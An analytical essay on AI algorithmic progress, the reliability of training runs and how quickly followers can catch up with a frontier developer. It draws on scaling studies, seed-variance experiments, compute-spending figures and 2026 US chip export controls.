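That baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, lets a model compare each token directly with earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. After they subtracted the error that no model could remove, the remaining error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C.

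The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. Under their formula, a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should each grow about tenfold, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it.

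Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the table shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's formula to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
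| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

By this accounting, two changes produced 88 percent of the progress, and one of them produced most of it. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. However, the Transformer's advantage was so large only because developers were also spending far more on compute, a factor Hanson had emphasised.

The total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the first version of the study for using LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to estimate gains at 10²³. The revised version still extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured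 range. The two large changes still account for most of the total at either extreme. More worryingly, LSTMs might scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning Transformers.

Some changes that look small may also be large. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and instead used an estimate of a 2× gain from earlier research. Forethought's 2026 reply, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰. Both of the studies behind these estimates found that the advantage grows with compute. If the higher estimates are right, mixture-of-experts models would be a third large contribution.

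### Progress since the Transformer

Every frontier developer already has the Transformer, so it no longer gives any of them a lead. Later changes are more relevant to whether one could get ahead today. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's formula, improvements to the core learning method have totaled less than 10× since 2018. He separately counts better data, methods for handling long texts, and more efficient use of chips.

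Better data may have mattered more than better model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. All the recipes used Transformers. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text gave a gain of 12.0× and the newer recipes 3.7×. These gains multiply to 44×, but the yearly rate they report for using both at once implies about 15× over the six years. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a collection from 2020, did much worse than the 2019 text, probably because it added variety, such as patents and legal opinions, that did not help on the tests.

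These models were small, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Larger models have more capacity to spare for mediocre text, so careful filtering may help them less. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to model design were valuable because they kept large training runs from breaking down, even if they saved little compute in small ones. Their 3.7× figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a frontier developer would lose without those changes.

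The public evidence suggests one very large advance in 2017, followed by many smaller ones in models and data. But these studies mostly leave out reinforcement learning, which probably produced the biggest leap of the last few years, according to Forethought. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before they answer improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning is an old method, and that it could not work on language models until they could succeed at some tasks by themselves. The studies also can't include methods that companies have kept secret. If Amodei is right that developers occasionally find a 10× improvement, a leader could have one that no outsider has measured.

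### Why more compute makes a large insight easier to find

Small experiments understate the Transformer's advantage. The Transformer needed about 8× less compute than the LSTM to reach the same error at low compute, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was already about 77× at the scale of 2017 frontier models. Kaplan's mistake was also hard to see at small scale. Byrnes suggests that it took two years to correct because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

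So the developers with the most compute are the most likely to notice the next large insight, and they also gain the most from it. This puts small teams at a disadvantage, but it also means several well-funded developers may notice the same insight at about the same time. Forethought argues that nobody could have kept the Transformer undiscovered for long while compute kept growing. By 2026, a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, but researchers could hardly miss even that.

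But if everyone misses such a method for a while, the eventual jump is larger. Compute for notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year. At that pace, the Transformer's advantage grows by about 70 percent a year. If it had been discovered five years later, its advantage at discovery would have been about 15 times as large. Whoever found it first would have had a bigger lead, but rivals would have needed fewer and cruder experiments to confirm that it worked.

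*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible reason why the important methods work best at large scale: researchers may have developed such methods because they expected to have more compute each year. If so, there could be good methods for small budgets that few people have looked for. A halt in compute growth would give all developers, including those with little compute, a reason to look for them.

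### A method nobody has found yet

All this evidence comes from methods that people have already discovered. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, expects progress to stay fairly smooth anyway. He argues that when many people work on a valuable problem, they find the easy improvements quickly, and few large ones remain for a single team to discover.

Critics object that this depends on what counts as one field. Many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers began, but most worked on balloons and airships, and few on powered aeroplanes. The same could happen in AI. Once a neglected method had succeeded, someone could always say that few people had been working in its particular field, so the theory would fit any outcome.

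Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In an area as important as AI, people notice the new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as happened with solar power and deep learning, so competitors have time to join in. He conceded that a private project can appear to come from nowhere, because outsiders see only the finished result. That exception seems more important now that frontier developers publish much less about their methods. Christiano gave something like Yudkowsky's scenario a probability of 10 to 20 percent.

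In 2025 Byrnes argued that a small team could still make the decisive discovery. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for its design to fit in the genome. People invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. In his view, language models get most of their ability from imitating human text and will not reach the same generality. An algorithm more like the brain's would need far less data, and he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run it at human level. A few people could then test ideas quickly without a data centre. He admits that hugely profitable breakthroughs have rarely gone undiscovered for long once they were possible, but gives a few examples that arguably did, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases.

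The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find and get working all at once. Even if the genome describes the algorithm briefly, researchers could still take decades to work it out, and nobody has shown that such an algorithm would run on a single graphics card. If Byrnes is right, reproduction would be very easy. He expects the groundwork to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. Anyone with the finished method and a gaming computer could then repeat the result. The first team would keep its lead only while it kept the last steps secret, unless its system improved so quickly that a lead of a few weeks was enough.

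Byrnes points readers to a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who puts the probability of such a scenario at about 3 percent. In Greenblatt's version, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He says he might raise his estimate slightly out of deference to people who think the scenario more likely. He expects the first version of a new method to work poorly and need a lot of computing power. He also counts the huge investment in AI so far as weak evidence against the scenario, by about 2 to 1.

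Greenblatt's estimate is for a world where the larger developers aren't deliberately holding back. If they paused for a long time, a small team would have longer to build a superintelligence first. He also thinks less extreme jumps are more likely. He gives about a 10 percent chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will occur before AI systems can fully automate AI research. A large developer might well make that advance, and a lead of that size would matter even if no small team ever built a superintelligence.

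### Whether researchers saw the ideas coming

Followers need less information from a leader if they can already guess roughly what it will do. A computer scientist argued in 2025 that they increasingly can, because the range of plausible designs for powerful AI is narrowing. For example, if the missing ability is to work on one task for weeks without losing track, the likely ingredients include summaries of earlier work, a memory the system can search and edit, internal states that carry over from one step to the next, longer training tasks, tools for managing plans, and regular updates that train past experience into the weights. If a leader succeeds with some combination of these, a well-funded follower can try the obvious combinations without being told which one worked.

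The same writer recalls seeing a plausible route to general AI by 2021, and says that the broad outlines of mixture-of-experts models, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents were predictable. What people published beforehand is better evidence than such recollections, because people easily remember expecting the ideas that later worked and forget the ones that failed.

The record of foreseeing advances is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling formulas in January 2020, before OpenAI presented GPT-3. The researchers correctly predicted that larger runs would keep reducing prediction error, but they were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Mixture-of-experts models also count as foreseen, since Robert Jacobs and colleagues described the idea in 1991, decades before it became common in large language models.

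The Transformer's growing advantage with compute is a counterexample. In 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, Joel Hestness and colleagues reported that changing a network's design had little effect on how quickly its error fell with scale. Someone who relied on that result would have expected the Transformer's advantage to stay about the same as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found steeper scaling for Transformers in speech, but they had to run their own experiments to test for it in language. So the published evidence had not clearly predicted the most valuable property of the innovation that ranks first in their accounting.

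Hanson's record supports the same conclusion. He was right that designs would converge and that cheaper hardware would revive old methods, but Cyc, the system he singled out, achieved little. The 2025 list of ingredients is in print, so anyone can check it against later systems. But the test will be easy to pass, because six ingredients allow 63 selections and a success with any of them would seem to confirm the prediction.

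A follower who correctly guesses the method must still find settings that make it work. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, one of the oldest rules for adjusting weights, was inherently worse for Transformers than a newer rule, Adam. A 2025 study found that the difference nearly disappears with the right settings. Yet when Gundlach and colleagues tried stochastic gradient descent, they found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer while processing more than 128 examples at a time.

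## Chance in training runs

A developer trying to reproduce a capability can use the right method and settings and still get a worse model through bad luck in training. Training software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. To measure how much chance matters, researchers repeat a run and change only the seed.

### Where chance enters

The seed usually sets the starting weights and the order in which the model sees its training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the effects of the two on a model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each case. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's average prediction error) was 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the order differed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105.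 Five runs per case are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits earlier findings that a very small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation in the final loss.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Chips round off their calculations, and the rounding can change with the type of chip and the order in which it adds numbers. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict how an environment responds to actions. With one seed, training collapsed on one graphics card but not on another, though the experiments don't show that the card caused the difference.

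Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model produces its own training examples. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 768 attempts for each update, 16 at each of 48 problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. If every problem is so hard that the model solves it only once in 1,000 attempts, 54 percent of updates will include at least one success. At one success in 100,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent will. Each success makes similar ones more likely, so a run that happens to find one early can pull far ahead of an identical run that doesn't.

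Hardware faults are common in runs that use thousands of chips for months. A fault that stops the run delays it but rarely changes the outcome, because developers save the weights regularly and restart from the last copy. Sudden jumps in the loss can do more harm. Some runs recover on their own, but others never fully recover unless the developer goes back to a state saved before the jump.

### What averages out in pretraining

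Small random effects tend to cancel when there are many of them. A pretraining run makes many thousands of updates, each based on a large batch of text, so no single batch matters much.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of how chance affects training runs. It compares 50 language models, 45 of them newly trained, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run made 143,000 updates on batches of about two million tokens, and the seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds in 48 of the 50 runs, but models of the same size often got different questions right. Agreement between two such models was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

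The loss of the other two runs, both at the largest size, jumped during training, and they finished well behind the rest. Ten runs is a small sample, but the two failures show that a sound recipe can still produce a bad run.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues repeated a much larger run ten times, each time training a model with 7 billion weights on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, but with different starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, the models averaged 70.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems.

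Training runs with nearly the same average score can differ more on particular tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-weight model, but their scores on a grammar test were up to 1.6 points apart. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most of its tests varied greatly over eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, even with the order of the text fixed. So a developer who repeats another's pretraining run can expect a model about as good overall, but can be less sure that it will match the original on any particular skill.

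### Why reinforcement learning is less reliable

Chance events don't average out when one of them changes everything that comes after it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so if it gets worse, its attempts do too, which can make it worse still.

*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports four runs that used the same recipe to train a 3-billion-weight model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The training method, GRPO, is widely used and scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. Two runs finished at 7.7 percent accuracy and the other two at between 43 and 47 percent, so the average of 26.4 percent was far from all four results. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs of another method with identical settings, one of which stayed fairly stable while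 the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

Training without reinforcement learning can also produce both good and bad runs. *GRAIN* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights to answer medical research questions. Their scores ranged from about 10 percent to nearly 70 percent, depending on the random seed. In the failed runs, successive batches pushed the weights in conflicting directions, so the updates largely cancelled out. A method that reduced these conflicts consistently brought the smaller model to around 70 percent.

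Other repeated runs gave similar results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three seeds for each of several recipes that train models to write code. The standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and at most 0.5 points for those with 32 billion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares two runs of one recipe. Their scores differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except one, where they differed by 4.0.

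Much of the apparent bad luck in training runs may come from unstable recipes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied systems that save time by training a model on attempts made by a slightly older version of itself. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of updates before the older version is replaced. Training stayed stable when the product of the two was below a certain value. Above it, runs tended to collapse after a predictable amount of training. Halving the learning rate could make a run stable, or it could only delay the collapse until twice as many updates had passed. Because this kind of collapse depends on the training settings, trying another random seed is a poor remedy for it.

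Khatri and colleagues found a similarly hidden problem. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When they used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling on their early recipe's performance rose from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem. Another developer who left out this detail could get worse results in every run and mistake a flaw in the recipe for bad luck.

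### How a smooth average hides success and failure

Suppose a model scores 90 percent if it learns a skill and 10 percent if it doesn't. If the chance of learning the skill rises with model size from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the average score over many runs rises steadily from 18 to 34, 50, 66 and 82 percent. But each run scores either 10 or 90 percent, so a developer that trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends on the random seeds.

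In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs usually rose more gradually.

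Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct digits, which can improve gradually, and still found the two groups.

They then took language models that other researchers had trained, replaced some of the last weights with random ones, and trained them further, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of training text. When 10 percent of the text came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the models with 500 million weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, which is what guessing would give. When more than 20 percent of the text came from MMLU, all 80 models learned the format. Models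 with 1.5 billion weights learned it reliably even at 10 percent, although they went through the training text five times instead of twice.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when skills appear, using the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The skill appeared abruptly, when the model began to use the right earlier tokens.

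If frontier models behave the same way, luck matters most when a capability is barely within reach. A developer might get it from one fortunate run, while a follower with the same budget fails. The follower could improve its odds by training a larger model or adding more relevant data. Understanding the cause of the failures helps too. On an artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues nudged the model towards the right earlier tokens, and it learned the task almost at once.

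Making models larger does not always remove chance from training. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

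### How well developers can predict a large run

The evidence for predictability is strongest for pretraining loss, which developers forecast from small models using scaling laws. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) tested how well this works for scores on particular tasks. The study used models with 190 million to 3.2 billion weights to predict a 13-billion-weight model's scores on 30 tests, by estimating its loss on each test and converting that loss into a score. On four of the tests, including MMLU, the error was about 2 to 3 percent of the true score. Errors tended to be larger on tests where the 13-billion-weight model's own score fluctuated more near the end of training.

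Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable. They described a model's success rate R after an amount of compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the success rate rises. If B is 2, the model has made 90 percent of the gain by three times C_mid. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000. In three shorter runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02 in either direction.

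This is good evidence that some recipes are reliable, but the forecast required completing half of the run it was predicting. A follower would have had to pay for that half before learning the odds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar success when extrapolating to twice the compute in mathematics, but less consistent results in coding and planning.

### Why a predictable loss does not guarantee an ability

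The loss is an average over all the text, and a particular skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and lacking it adds 5 units to the loss on each of those tokens. The overall loss then rises by only 0.00005, about 1/150 of the random variation between runs of the 300-million-weight model. A developer could therefore predict the loss almost perfectly and still not know whether the model would have the skill.

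Zhao and colleagues found that training loss for their 80 language models formed a single smooth cluster, while loss on the exam questions split into separate groups. In *Reward Observability*, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, yet their prediction error on held-out data kept falling as they collapsed. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, success rates on problems from the same collection as the training problems kept rising after progress on other tests had stalled.

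Repeated runs may also all fail only because the researchers stopped training too soon. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, and all ten still scored no better than chance on MMLU after 210 billion tokens. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens.

### What a lucky run costs to repeat

If a recipe succeeds with probability q and each run costs C, one success costs C/q on average. At q = 0.2 that is 5C, but another developer that pays for exactly five runs has only a 67 percent chance of at least one success.

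| Chance of success per run | Average number of runs needed | Chance of success within five runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 97% | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 67% | 11 |
| 5% | 20 | 23% | 45 |

Suppose a run costs $100 million and takes three months. A developer that succeeds at the first attempt spends $100 million and can then copy the weights for nothing. If each run has a probability q = 0.2 of success, a follower should expect to spend $500 million. If it can do only one run at a time, success will take 15 months on average. With enough chips for five runs at once, it has a two in three chance of success after three months.

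The follower saves money if it can recognise failures early. On average it has (1 − q)/q failures before a success, so if it stops each one after a fraction f of the run, the expected cost is

C + fC(1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.2, stopping failed runs a quarter of the way through cuts the expected cost from 5C to 2C, but failures may be hard to recognise that early. In the two bad runs at 410 million weights, statistics calculated from the weights looked unusual long before the test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. Stopping failures at that point would only cut the expected cost to about 4.4C. A developer that stops sooner may also discard a run in which the skill would have appeared late.

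Saved checkpoints help more when the uncertain part of training comes at the end, because a developer can pretrain a model once and repeat only the reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Making five attempts at that stage instead of one would have raised total training compute by about 14 percent. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, five attempts would triple the total. Repeating this stage is becoming more expensive, since OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

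Rerunning the end of pretraining takes little compute, but it barely changes the model's performance. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that went through the last tenth of its training three times, each time with different text. Its average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent. A developer with a poor run therefore probably has to go back to a state saved before the trouble began. The same stability lets a lucky developer train its successful model further without much risk of losing what it gained.

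### The missing repeats at the frontier

Nobody has published repeated runs of a frontier model, so q is unknown for these models. Each of Madaan and colleagues' ten runs used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND, roughly 1/35 of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Repeating a large run is expensive, and a developer that could afford a second one would usually rather train a better model. Even *SPICE* (2026), whose models have at most 551 million weights, uses only one seed per setting and uses the compute to find good settings instead.

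The small number of repeats also limits what successful runs can show about reliability. If 63 percent of runs failed, three runs in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. Even ten successes in a row can't rule out a 25 percent failure rate at the 5 percent significance level. Published results probably also make training look more reliable than it is. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, argues that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

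Frontier companies keep producing better models, which would be difficult if most of their large runs failed completely. But they may be restarting bad runs from saved checkpoints, and a run can succeed overall without acquiring a particular skill. A company that has trained only one model of a given size may not know whether a second run would produce the same abilities.

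## How computing power limits who can follow

A follower needs computing power for three things: experiments to work out the training method, the final run that produces the model, and running the model afterwards. A company may be able to afford one of these but not the others. The quoted cost of a frontier model usually covers only the final run, which at OpenAI in 2024 was the smallest of the three.

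### Where a developer's compute goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of the models it released took 9.6 percent of that, or about $500 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Running finished models cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI used.

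Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over twelve months MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs took about 22.6 percent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

A follower that knew exactly what had worked could skip most of the experiments and pay perhaps a tenth of what the leader paid. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, whose compute could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both followers still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so a tenth is probably the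 least a follower would pay.

Budgets have risen quickly since then. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress, projects that a leading developer in 2027 will use 35 percent of its compute on research experiments and 20 percent on synthetic data. If that is roughly right, the search for a recipe will remain a larger expense than the final training run.

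### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who can afford a capability and when. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of compute b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on how much computation chips provide per dollar. The compute then produces performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on algorithmic efficiency. Putting the two together gives

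p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new levels first (the performance effect). For example, training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford it, but the largest investors had moved on to harder tasks.

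A capability that costs $100 million when the leader first reaches it would cost about $11 million two years later if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or about $2.8 million if it improved sixfold a year. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years, which would halve both figures.

More generally, if a follower can spend 1/K of what the leader spent, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the follower must wait

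ln K / ln g years.

A follower with $10 million (K = 10) would wait 2.1 years if the cost of matching the capability fell threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it fell sixfold. After two years, a leader that kept spending $100 million would have a model that would originally have cost $900 million at the slower rate or $3.6 billion at the faster one. The follower would therefore get the old capability without overtaking the leader. If that capability is dangerous, it will still be as dangerous two years later unless people have built defences against it in the meantime.

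Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, one of three assumptions they later relax. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the leader's compute grows at that rate and the follower's doesn't grow at all, K rises fivefold each year. If efficiency triples each year, the follower then waits about a year and a half longer for each year's new capabilities than for the previous year's. A follower can shorten its wait by raising its own budget. If the one with $10 million doubled its spending every year, its wait would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3.

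The second assumption is that all developers benefit equally from improvements in efficiency. Frontier companies now keep many of their methods secret. If secret methods make the leader four times as efficient as anyone using public ones, the leader's $100 million run would cost the follower $400 million. If public methods improve threefold a year, the follower with $10 million then waits 3.4 years instead of 2.1.

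The third assumption is that developers can use only the models they train themselves. But if the leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, a follower can have the capability immediately. Selling access to a model also spreads its abilities, but the seller can watch how customers use it and cut them off.

The leader's advantage also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs could identify handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer had little left to gain.

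### How fast the cost falls

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they estimated the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

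The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others. It combines results from many tests into a single capability score C and assumes that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

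This result depends heavily on k. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the progress must come from better methods and data. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across all three generations, the uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated higher rates. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took several scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a score fell by a median of 16× a year, and by a weighted average of about 60×. A critic objected that the result depended on two models whose developers had used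 a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing those two models lowered the weighted average to 44× but left the median at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong but still thought the method unreliable, because the rates for different scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000×.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure is for pretraining alone, whereas Scher's also includes gains from later training, such as teaching models to reason before they answer. Scher also measures how little compute others need to match an existing model, which they can do by distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger one's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used for the larger model. Distillation can't take a developer beyond the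 best model available to copy from, so it produces a large access effect and almost no performance effect. The sixfold estimate leaves out distilled models.

Some of the difference between the estimates is error. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, which makes the compute needed for real ability seem to fall faster than it does. Comparing two models released close together can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 244 million a year. The lower estimates have problems too. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which the economist Parker Whitfill has argued could distort the rate substantially in either direction.

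Epoch AI's review gives a guess of about 10× a year for the true rate, including later training, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with a range of 2× to 200×. Projecting the highest rates far ahead gives implausible results. At 60× a year, for example, a $100 million capability would cost less than $500 after three years. A rate of 10× to 20× over the first year seems plausible for a follower that can train on the leader's outputs, while 3× to 6× is a safer assumption for one that can't.

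### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Developers with little compute may gain less from knowing a method, because some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, as the earlier comparison of Transformers and LSTMs showed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations between 2012 and 2023 improved the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of less than 100, or at most 1.5× a year. The usual estimate is a factor of 22,000, or 2.5× a year. A university can therefore read every paper and still fall further behind. It also has to wait for somebody else to run the large experiments that show which methods are worth using.

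### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Its rules stopped them from buying the best chips, but apparently not from renting the same chips in data centres abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rented compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites this estimate and a projection of one third by the end of 2027.

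A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

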